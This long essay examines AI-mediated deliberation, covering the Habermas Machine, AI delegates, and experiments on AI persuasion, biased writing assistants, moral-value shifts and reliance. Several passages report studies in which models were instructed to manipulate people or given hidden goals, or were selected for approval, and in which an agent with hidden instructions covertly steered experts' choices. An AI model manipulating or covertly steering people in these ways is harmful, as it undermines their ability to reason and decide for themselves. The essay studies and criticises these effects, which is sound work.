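A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, usually with a reason. A language model uses all the opinions to draft sixteen possible statements for the group. A reward model trained on earlier participants' rankings then predicts how each member would rank the sixteen drafts, based on that member's opinion. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winning draft. It repeats the process to get several statements to show the group.

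The people themselves then vote by ranking the statements they see. Each person writes a private critique of the top-ranked one. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the top-ranked statement to draft and select revised versions, which the group also ranks. Finally, everyone chooses between the top-ranked original statement and the top-ranked revised one. A round takes about fifteen minutes.

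The simulated and real elections both use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Suppose three residents of the invented town have written opinions about the four-storey blocks, and the reward model gives three draft statements these scores.

| | A: build as planned | B: build lower, away from the old street | C: build nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 3 | 2 | 0 |
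| Shopkeeper | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Retired teacher | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Only the order within each row counts. B beats A because the shopkeeper and the teacher prefer it, and it beats C because the tenant and the shopkeeper prefer it, so B wins. Counting first choices would have produced a three-way tie. Adding the scores would have made C the winner, with 6 points against 5 for B and 4 for A, only because the teacher's opinion was so strongly worded. In their 2026 paper on the machine, Tessler and colleagues explain that adding scores assumes strength of feeling can be compared between people, and that it tempts people to exaggerate.

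Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories, rating each chain by its narrowest win. One statement ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than any chain back. The method also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all the drafts.

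The outcome depends heavily on the accuracy of the predictions. If the reward model wrongly predicted that the shopkeeper would rank A above B, A would win the simulated election, and the residents might never see B.

Suppose they do see it. The teacher complains that "lower" could mean anything, and the tenant complains that nobody has promised any cheap flats. The machine might then write a fourth statement that caps the blocks at three storeys and reserves a third of the flats for local people. If all three residents choose it over B in the final vote, they may just like the new terms better. But the tenant has also read the teacher's reasons for caring about the street, and may now care about it a little himself.

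### How it compared with human mediators

In 75 groups of six, the researchers picked one member at random to mediate. They trained these mediators to write group statements and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer on average, at 126 words against 105, but the researchers adjusted for length and found that participants still endorsed them more strongly.

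Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine therefore did modestly better than amateurs. The comparison covered only first drafts, because this experiment had no critique round, and it doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional mediator.

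The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. According to the 2026 paper, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed highly. The small reward model also outperformed a much larger general-purpose model, mainly because it was trained on people's rankings in this task. The system therefore succeeds more by selecting for predicted approval than by writing well, which makes it a fair test case for worries about optimised consent. The researchers ran the experiments in 2023 with a model far weaker than current ones. A new version would probably write better statements and might also be better at changing people's views.

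Revision gave minority opinions more weight in the statements. The researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Presumably the first statement leaned towards the majority, the minority objected, and the machine's revision reflected the objections.

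Participants' own opinions tended to move the other way, toward the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Inconsistent answers alone would tend to make the minority grow more often, since a majority has more members to lose. The majority may have had the better arguments more often. People may also give way more easily once a statement has acknowledged their objection, which would help the group to agree whether or not the objection was good.

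### Better wording or changed opinions

The experiments give separate evidence for the two explanations of rising approval. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time, but perhaps only because they had put in more effort by then. To check, the researchers had 245 new participants write critiques and then judge statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. Participants preferred the statements that drew on the critiques. Since the same people judged both kinds at the same stage, a change in their opinions can't explain the preference. The text had improved by their standards, though some may have preferred it only because it reflected their own criticism.

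The researchers asked participants before and after the session how far they agreed with fixed positions such as "Taxes are too high". They calculated each group's agreement as the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Better drafting can't directly explain this, because the positions were worded the same way both times.

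Agreement did not change when 372 participants read and rated one another's opinions without mediation. But groups with a human mediator converged about as much in rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. This second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it only suggests that a statement people like can bring them closer together, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

In surveys after each round, participants said 30 per cent of the time that their view had moved closer to the group's, and 60 per cent of the time that it had not changed. Yet two thirds of the time they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of their current view. Apparently some people changed their minds, while others found that the machine's statement expressed their existing view better than their own text had.

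A third possibility is that people approved of a statement they didn't fully believe. The 2026 paper defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A resident could endorse a statement as a fair account of the meeting without changing her own opinion.

These results show that both wording and opinions changed, but not how much each contributed to the rise in approval. To measure that, participants would have to rate the first statement again at the end. If approval of the town's first draft rose from 40 to 50 per cent on the second rating, and the final draft got 70, about ten points would come from changes in the residents and twenty from changes in the draft. The experiments also can't separate changes in values from changes in beliefs, and because the second measurement came straight after the session, they don't show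 whether either kind of change lasted. The attitudes that shifted in Dallas had largely drifted back within a year.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. This virtual citizens' assembly met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again, and on some questions separate groups moved in the same direction. Opinions on Brexit did not change, but support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent.

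Separate groups might have shifted in similar ways because the better arguments persuaded them, or because the same machine pushed them all in one direction. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the machine's statements leaned towards it, and found no significant relationship. That is reassuring about crude bias, but it doesn't rule out subtler bias, such as making one side's reasons sound more sensible.

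### What the critics object to

Two scholars criticised the design in 2025. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but thinks using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the rationality implicit in the system. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects in more detail that the system treats agreement as the goal, takes participants' preferences as given and never has them answer one another.

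Palomo Hernández criticizes the machine's goal, arguing that it counts as a failure if it produces no agreement. In his reading, Habermas thought people in a discussion must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and that any outcome must stay open to challenge. Habermas apparently shared the complaint. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post about a report in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, says he thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was being used for promotion. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name in future.

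Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. This is only a partial answer, because whether the system reports a disagreement depends on people's predicted preferences. A statement that the residents disagree about the old street can win only if the reward model predicts that they will rank it above one that glosses over the dispute.

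The same objection applies to human mediators, who are usually there to get a settlement. Those in the experiment also earned a bonus for popular statements. But a person writes one or two versions, while the machine tests sixteen against a prediction for each member, and its developers could raise that to thousands. The more versions it tests, the more likely it is to find one that people approve of for a poor reason, such as vagueness. The 2026 paper warns that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might lead to short, bland statements.

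A more serious fault is that participants never talk to each other. In each round, they write twice and judge statements three times, always alone. Palomo Hernández concludes that this is not a deliberative process at all, and Reber, in *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse*, says that such systems are more like sophisticated surveys. Participants can still learn each other's reasons. The tenant, for example, can read the teacher's worry about the street in the group statement, but only in the machine's words, and he can't ask her what she meant. She will see his answer only if the machine includes it in the revised statement, after which the round ends.

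This fault comes from the procedure rather than from AI, since human mediators face it too when they use "caucus" mediation, meeting each party separately. Tessler and colleagues argue that people may write more frankly when nobody is watching, but concede that separating them can reduce trust and empathy. A town could avoid most of the problem by having residents discuss the machine's drafts face to face.

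The machine can take account of people changing their minds, because after the critiques it makes new predictions from new text. The objection about preferences is too strong if it denies this. Palomo Hernández's deeper point is that deliberation should give people room to consider what they ought to want, and no stage of the procedure tests whether a preference is well founded. If the shopkeeper wrongly believes that the blocks will have no parking, his ranking counts as much as anyone's. An ordinary election has the same defect. Citizens' assemblies usually try to correct it by hearing experts before they decide, but the virtual assembly left that stage out.

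Some of his other criticisms do not apply to this version of the machine. He calls its idea of fairness utilitarian, which was true of a 2022 predecessor that added up predicted agreement, but this version uses the Schulze method, which relies only on rankings. He also objects that a language model wrote the discussion questions and the researchers filtered them, but he accepts that a community could supply its own. He says many of his criticisms apply to other organised forms of deliberation, although he thinks the machine makes several of the problems worse.

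The problems specific to AI concern scale and prediction. A biased human mediator can distort only the meetings he attends, while a biased model could run thousands. The 2026 paper notes that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Someone misunderstood by a human mediator will often notice and speak up, but she may not know when an AI delegate has voted against her preferences.

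### The developers' case

Tessler and colleagues set out their broader case at a workshop in April 2025 and in the 2026 paper. They start from James Fishkin's point that it is hard to include everyone, treat them equally and have them think carefully, all at once. Elections do well on inclusion and equality, while deliberative polls do well on equality and careful thought but involve few people. Deliberation can also be slow. In the United States, patients, doctors and members of the public helped design a widely praised new system for allocating donated kidneys, but the process took twenty years.

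The machine writes a statement in seconds, and its developers suggest a way to use it with a thousand residents. It would write a common statement for each of a hundred tables of ten, then merge those statements in groups of ten, and finally merge the ten results into one. People could inspect the statements at every level. Nobody has shown that this works, and it might disadvantage scattered minorities. A view held by two people at every table could be lost in any of the three rounds of compromise, even though two hundred residents share it.

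They also acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts, so a group with false beliefs may get a false statement. When it combines a thousand opinions, people will struggle to tell whether it has invented some of them. Participants could cheat, for instance by writing a more extreme opinion than they hold so that the machine predicts they will reject a compromise. The experiments had no political stakes, so participants had little reason to try this.

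The most useful safeguard they propose is to show each participant the system's otherwise hidden prediction of how she would rank the statements and let her correct it. They also suggest that the system ask clarifying questions when it is unsure, that human facilitators edit its drafts, and that its statements serve as proposals, never as binding policy. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the 2024 experiments, similarly calls for AI to support the human relationships in democratic participation.

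One of the developers' proposals would make the machine more like the invented housing system. An AI assistant could talk to each participant before the group meets, explain the issue and help her put her view into words. That might help people who find writing difficult, and it could correct the shopkeeper's mistake about parking. But the developers warn that one-to-one coaching can build rapport, which increases the risk of manipulation. If the same company ran the coach and the mediator and trained both to win approval, the coach could learn to produce opinions that are easy to reconcile.

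### Sending a delegate

An AI delegate takes part in a deliberation in a person's place, whereas an AI mediator still needs people to read and write. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where such delegates deliberate with one another. A user's agent interviews her and keeps a written memory of her views. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those where it judges it knows enough about her, and writes an opinion on her behalf. Agents can also propose group statements. Every agent ranks the proposals, and the site picks a winner by the Schulze method.

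The user can edit her agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time. Once a week, the site emails her the recent action by her agent that another language model rates as most likely to misrepresent her.

By the time of the report, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations, or about fifteen opinions each. Few people would find time to write that many. With an agent, a nurse who works nights could have a say in decisions she would otherwise never hear about. This is a gain, because the people who attend public meetings are often those with time to spare.

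It isn't clear that the opinions an agent writes are its user's own. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is most alike. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory opened with the same phrase. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as alike, and longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive.

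Low and colleagues think the agent may be expressing the language model's default view instead of using its information about the user. The evidence is limited because only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may already have had more unusual views. If the explanation is right, adding more delegates would make a deliberation look more representative while mostly repeating the model's default view. This would resemble the role-model illustration, in which a system that conveys one trait too often gradually shifts a whole population towards it.

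Even if a delegate represented its user's views perfectly, the user would never hear the other participants' reasons. Suppose the retired teacher sends an agent to discuss the blocks, and the tenant's agent explains that he will have to leave the town where he grew up. If the teacher's agent keeps to her recorded views, the argument can't change its position, and the deliberation only counts opinions that people already held. If the agent changes its position, it is guessing how she would have responded, and it commits her to a view she has never considered.

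Low and colleagues mention a standard from Jarrett and colleagues, under which a faithful agent brings the group to the same outcome as the person it represents would have. An agent could meet that standard by guessing well enough what she would have concluded. But there may be no single conclusion she would have reached, since her conclusion can depend on which argument she hears first. Joshua Cohen's account also requires that she be able to regard the outcome as the product of her own deliberation, and she could not honestly do so. She would also miss whatever people gain from practice at deliberating.

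Elected politicians raise a similar difficulty because they change their minds in debates that most voters never watch. But voters can question politicians and remove them, and there are few enough for journalists to follow. The teacher can correct her delegate too, if she reads the weekly email and notices what is wrong. A better delegate might bring her the strongest objection it had met and ask what she thought before it changed her position. That would restore some of what she had lost, but it would take up time the delegate was supposed to save.

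Low and colleagues also found a trade-off when they used two language models to judge ten ways of turning the agents' opinions into a single statement. No method was best at producing both statements that agents would recognise as their own and statements that a policymaker could act on.

### Who would take part

People who tested the Habermas Machine knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. The 2026 paper says they often liked the process and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. It also cites Gelauff and colleagues, who found that people on Stanford's platform rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as human-moderated ones. However, everyone in these studies had already agreed to take part.

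People who are only considering AI-mediated deliberation seem more reluctant. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) summarises a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when told that AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The study didn't show them anything an AI mediator had written, so it measured their reaction to the idea. Some might have changed their minds after trying it, but organisers would first have to persuade them to take part.

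If sceptics stay away, the results could be skewed even when the mediator is fair. Suppose half the residents of the invented town distrust AI, and 10 per cent of them accept an invitation, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Sceptics would then make up only a quarter of the meeting. Organisers routinely balance assemblies by age and region, but they would notice this gap only if they asked about attitudes to AI. The gap would matter most if the sceptics also differed on the question at hand, for instance because they distrust the developer as well as the software. Offering some tables with a human mediator might persuade more of them to attend. Offering them an AI delegate probably wouldn't help, since using one requires more trust in AI than attending a meeting does.

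## What AI persuasion changes

Unlike the Habermas Machine, the council's system in the invented town talked to residents between drafts, so it could try to persuade them one at a time. Researchers usually test this kind of influence by instructing a chatbot to argue for one side and measuring how the people who talk to it change. Most of the outcomes they have measured are poor evidence about values.

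A resident who talks to the system about the four-storey blocks could change in any of these ways, listed roughly from the shallowest to the deepest:

1. Words: she writes a comment in favour of the blocks.
2. Belief: she now thinks that new flats would bring rents down.
3. Attitude: she gives the plan a higher rating.
4. Act: she signs a petition for the blocks or gives money to the campaign.
5. Value: she cares less about old streets, and judges other plans accordingly.

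The order isn't strict. Someone may donate a pound without changing her attitude to the cause, and an attitude to the death penalty is probably closer to a person's values than an attitude to parking charges. Changes at any level can also fade. Values last by definition, so a rating taken ten minutes after a conversation can't show that a value has changed. By Bowles's test, a change in values should also show up in situations unlike the one that produced it.

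### Attitudes after one conversation

Most of the evidence is about attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated the statements again. In the average condition, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

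A year later, some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired participants with a human or an AI without telling them which. The first two experiments covered ten British policies. AI moved attitudes by 13.9 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, while ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, reached 8.3, although they had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. After about eight more hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7.

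Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human. In the invented town, 60 residents in 100 did not approve of the first draft. If the system persuaded 48 per cent of them, approval would rise by about 29 points, almost all of the rise from 40 to 70, without any improvement to the plan. This probably overstates the effect, because a few opponents and a few supporters would switch sides if simply asked the same question again. Even so, persuasion on the scale seen in these experiments could account for much of the rise.

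### Facts, framing and tailoring

Tailoring arguments to each listener, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point on average in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The researchers gave some models information about the person, including their starting attitude and their reasons for it. They also randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Instructions to give facts and evidence shifted attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

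Moral reframing, the strategy that appeals most directly to values, performed poorly. This suggests that the conversations worked mainly by changing people's beliefs about the policies. The evidence is indirect, because the study measured agreement with policies and didn't separate beliefs from values.

The 2026 experiments also suggest that the amount of information matters. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted statistically for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. This doesn't prove that the number of claims caused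 those differences, since the limits also changed the length and pace of the conversation.

It also isn't clear why making more claims should be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, people could still be weighing reasons. But people may also treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which comes closer to bypassing their reasoning.

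The claims were often wrong. In the 2025 study, automated fact-checking rated 81 per cent of them as accurate overall, but instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its figure from 78 to 62 per cent. False claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, because instructing a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes more claims also makes more mistakes. Listeners mostly failed to notice the false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

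One part of the 2025 study is especially close to optimised consent. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least twelve candidate replies. The Habermas Machine similarly selects among sixteen drafts, but it selects for endorsement of a text rather than a change in the person. With two openly available models, using the reward model made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The gain in persuasion was much smaller for leading commercial models. Williams and colleagues had to simulate their users, so the 2025 study is better evidence that selecting for agreement can change real people, at least for a short time.

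### Correcting false beliefs

The same abilities can help people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI system durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found a reduction even when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on special trust in machines. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports that chatbots succeeded even though people perceived them as AI.

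If the council's system correctly tells a shopkeeper that the blocks will have parking, and he changes his mind for that reason, it has helped him. Under premise 4, a change is objectionable only if it comes about in the wrong way. But the size of a change doesn't show whether the reasons for it were good. Later work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

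### Donations, petitions and manipulation

People give something up when they act, so their actions are harder to dismiss as politeness than their survey answers. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, so it may mostly have shown people how to act on a concern for children they already had.

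Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether manipulation makes AI more persuasive. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investment and health. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro when it was told to use tactics such as appeals to fear and false urgency. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A third group read cards that argued for one side, as a baseline for measuring what a conversation adds to one-sided text.

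On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8 per cent when not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to agree to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards. Neither significantly affected donations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and attempts to disparage other groups with more, though these are only correlations. In finance and health, the version instructed to manipulate did better than the other on some measures. On health, the version without that instruction was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

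Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the number of manipulative tactics a model uses doesn't reliably predict how much it will influence people. A developer could therefore remove every threat and appeal to guilt from the housing system, and it could still change residents' minds about as well. This supports treating optimised consent as a separate problem from manipulation. The study's results in India also usually differed from those in the other two countries, which makes the numbers from British studies harder to generalise.

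### Writing assistants that lean one way

A writing assistant can influence someone who never asked for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. The suggestions affected both the opinions in their posts and the attitudes they reported in a survey afterwards.

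A larger study, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, followed in March 2026. In two experiments with 2,582 people, those who used a biased assistant moved towards its position, according to the study's abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Warning people about the assistant's bias did not prevent the shift. By contrast, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to copy an AI system's mistakes in a classification task. Classification has right answers, which may make it easier for people to act on a warning.

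One explanation is that people persuade themselves when they put a view into their own words. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes another possibility. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they had to choose from those the assistant offered. A resident who reads five favourable facts out of twenty is in a similar position. The study did not set out to prove a causal effect, so this account is plausible but unproven.

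Comments written with AI help are also weak evidence of what people think. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that AI writing help systematically changes how readers perceive writers and their opinions. A council that reads such comments could therefore misjudge what residents think, even if the residents' attitudes had not changed.

### Moral judgements

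Very few experiments have tried to measure changes in values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe their experiment as the first to show that chatbots can influence moral values in a chosen direction. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

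The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, high ratings fell from an average of about 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation, and then to 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 of them who had given low ratings, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings in the control conversations barely changed.

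With this design, chance variation in someone's first rating could look like persuasion. Suppose her settled rating of a scenario is 7, but she happens to give it 8 on the first day. The chatbot will argue for leniency, and her next rating will probably be lower whatever it says. The control scenarios mixed high and low ratings, so such drift would mostly cancel out in their average, and comparing against them would not correct for it. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but choosing the direction at random would have been a more convincing safeguard.

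Even if the effect is real, it may not be a change in values, because participants re-rated the same scenarios they had discussed. They may have remembered the chatbot's argument about the manager, or their own last answer, without becoming more tolerant of favouritism in general. Their ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved did not change consistently. Teng and colleagues regard punishment as a separate kind of judgement, so this doesn't contradict their result, but it isn't evidence of a wider change either. To show a change in values, they would need to test participants on new scenarios that raise the same moral question, preferably months later.

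### How much lasts

| Outcome | Study | Last measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and attitudes | Jakesch and colleagues | After the writing task | Shift towards the assistant's side |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Costello and colleagues | Two months | Reduction still present |
| Attitude to a policy | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36 to 42 per cent of the effect left |
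| Attitude to a policy | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points left out of 12.9 |
| Beliefs and acts | Akbulut and colleagues | Same session | More change than with cards on most policy and finance measures |
| Donation | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |
| Judgement of particular moral cases | Teng and colleagues | Two weeks | Shift still present |
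| Value, tested on new cases | None of these studies | | |

A sceptic can point out that most of the effect on attitudes disappears, as one would expect if adult values are fairly stable. The 1.9 points come from 2,782 people who answered a follow-up survey that the researchers had not planned, and the true figure could be as low as 0.4. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also volunteers paid to hold a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Outside a survey, few people may want to discuss rail policy with a chatbot for that long, and those who do will also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns. They may also discount a system they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people rated a model as less persuasive when they had reason to think it was biased.

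These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that one conversation can fundamentally change a person. They are weaker evidence against the idea that repeated conversations can, because they mostly tested one conversation per issue. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. They also note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange messages with voters.

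Repeated conversations could shift a person's attitude further than a single one. Suppose each conversation moves her 10 points, and 40 per cent of any shift survives until the next month. If she has one conversation a month, always with a system on the same side, her shift just after each conversation will approach 16.7 points (the solution to E = 10 + 0.4E), falling to 6.7 just before the next. If the conversations alternate between opposing sides, she will instead swing about 7 points one way and then 7 the other. This calculation assumes that every conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful if she keeps hearing the same arguments. It also assumes that the shift fades when the conversations stop, so it describes an attitude maintained by repeated conversations better than a new value.

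Research on repeated exposure to biased AI has mostly used simpler tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants completed 300 trials. In each, they judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased system's answer. They changed their answer on about a third of the trials where the system disagreed with them, and their judgements became more biased. It is unknown whether people's views about fairness or loyalty would change in the same way.

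But a temporary change would be enough for the council's vote. If the system raises approval by 13 points in the week of the decision, the council will adopt the plan, and the blocks will still be there ten months later, when most residents have gone back to their old opinions.

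## Dependence on AI for judgement and company

After the vote on the blocks, a resident of the invented town may never use the council's system again but still talk to an ordinary AI assistant every day. Although nobody has told this assistant to persuade her of anything, it could still affect what she values, because she relies on it where she used to rely on herself, her neighbours or a newspaper. She might rely on it for information, defer to it on value judgements, turn to it for comfort, or lose the skills and relationships she would need to manage without it.

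### How reliance could change values

An assistant that supplies information has to leave most things out. If its accounts of housing usually cover rents and parking but rarely the history of a street, its user will have fewer occasions to care about that history. Ready answers may also make people less aware of what they don't know. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw deliberately wrong hints from AI, they admitted ignorance far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Daniel came to love jazz because he suspected he was missing something, and people who feel sure of their answers will suspect that less often.

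Deferring to AI on value judgements could shape a person's values through habit. Suppose she asks whether it is selfish to object to the blocks, and accepts the answer because the assistant gave it. That settles only one case, but if she acts on a hundred such answers, she may come to see herself as someone who puts newcomers first, and judge new cases accordingly.

Emotional reliance on an AI companion could change what a user expects from other people. A companion that is always available and needs nothing in return may make friends' needs look like faults. The user would then value reciprocity less, even if the companion had never discussed friendship.

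People who lose a skill may also stop wanting to use it, much as Elster's fox stopped wanting the grapes it could not reach. A resident who no longer knows how to argue with her neighbours may decide that public meetings were never worth much. There is some evidence that skills fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared Polish doctors' unaided examinations before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool. The share in which they found potentially cancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, though the study was observational and something other than the tool may have caused the fall.

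Working relationships can weaken too. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, and *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that employees often took questions to Claude instead of colleagues. Deseret News (2025) quotes a senior engineer who heard from junior staff less often but thought AI answered their questions faster and more effectively.

These are plausible ways for values to change. Most of the research measures reliance itself, and very little of it follows people's values.

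### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how far experts follow an AI agent on judgement calls, where the evidence supports more than one answer. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), notes that such decisions depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them.

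The participants were 50 professional analysts with experience in causal inference, the methods for working out whether one thing caused another. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, to assess an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend or end it. They made four choices: whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or per unit of cost, which of two methods to use to compare farms, whether to assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms, and whether to weight the results by production or count each farm equally.

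For each choice and for the final recommendation, the researchers flipped a coin to set which side the agent would favour. Participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

Such choices can determine the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that one large farm grows 90 per cent of the cooperative's crops and gains 1 per cent from the programme, while nine small farms grow the rest and gain 6 per cent each. The average gain is 1.5 per cent if weighted by production, but 5.5 per cent if every farm counts equally. The trial's threshold for a worthwhile gain was 3 to 4 per cent, so the analyst's choice of weights would decide whether the programme survived. That choice is partly a value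 judgement about whose gains matter.

Across four analytical decisions, participants went along with the agent 86 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50, so changing the side the agent favoured shifted the probability of a given choice by 72 percentage points. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* gives the rate for each decision: 92 per cent for the measure of productivity, 90 for the weights, 82 for the method and 81 for which farms to include. Participants who had already stated a view switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 per cent when it agreed.

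The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54 per cent of participants recommended that, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the other side, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069). By then participants could compare their estimate with the threshold, but the agent had already influenced how they calculated that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the programme from the coin flips alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

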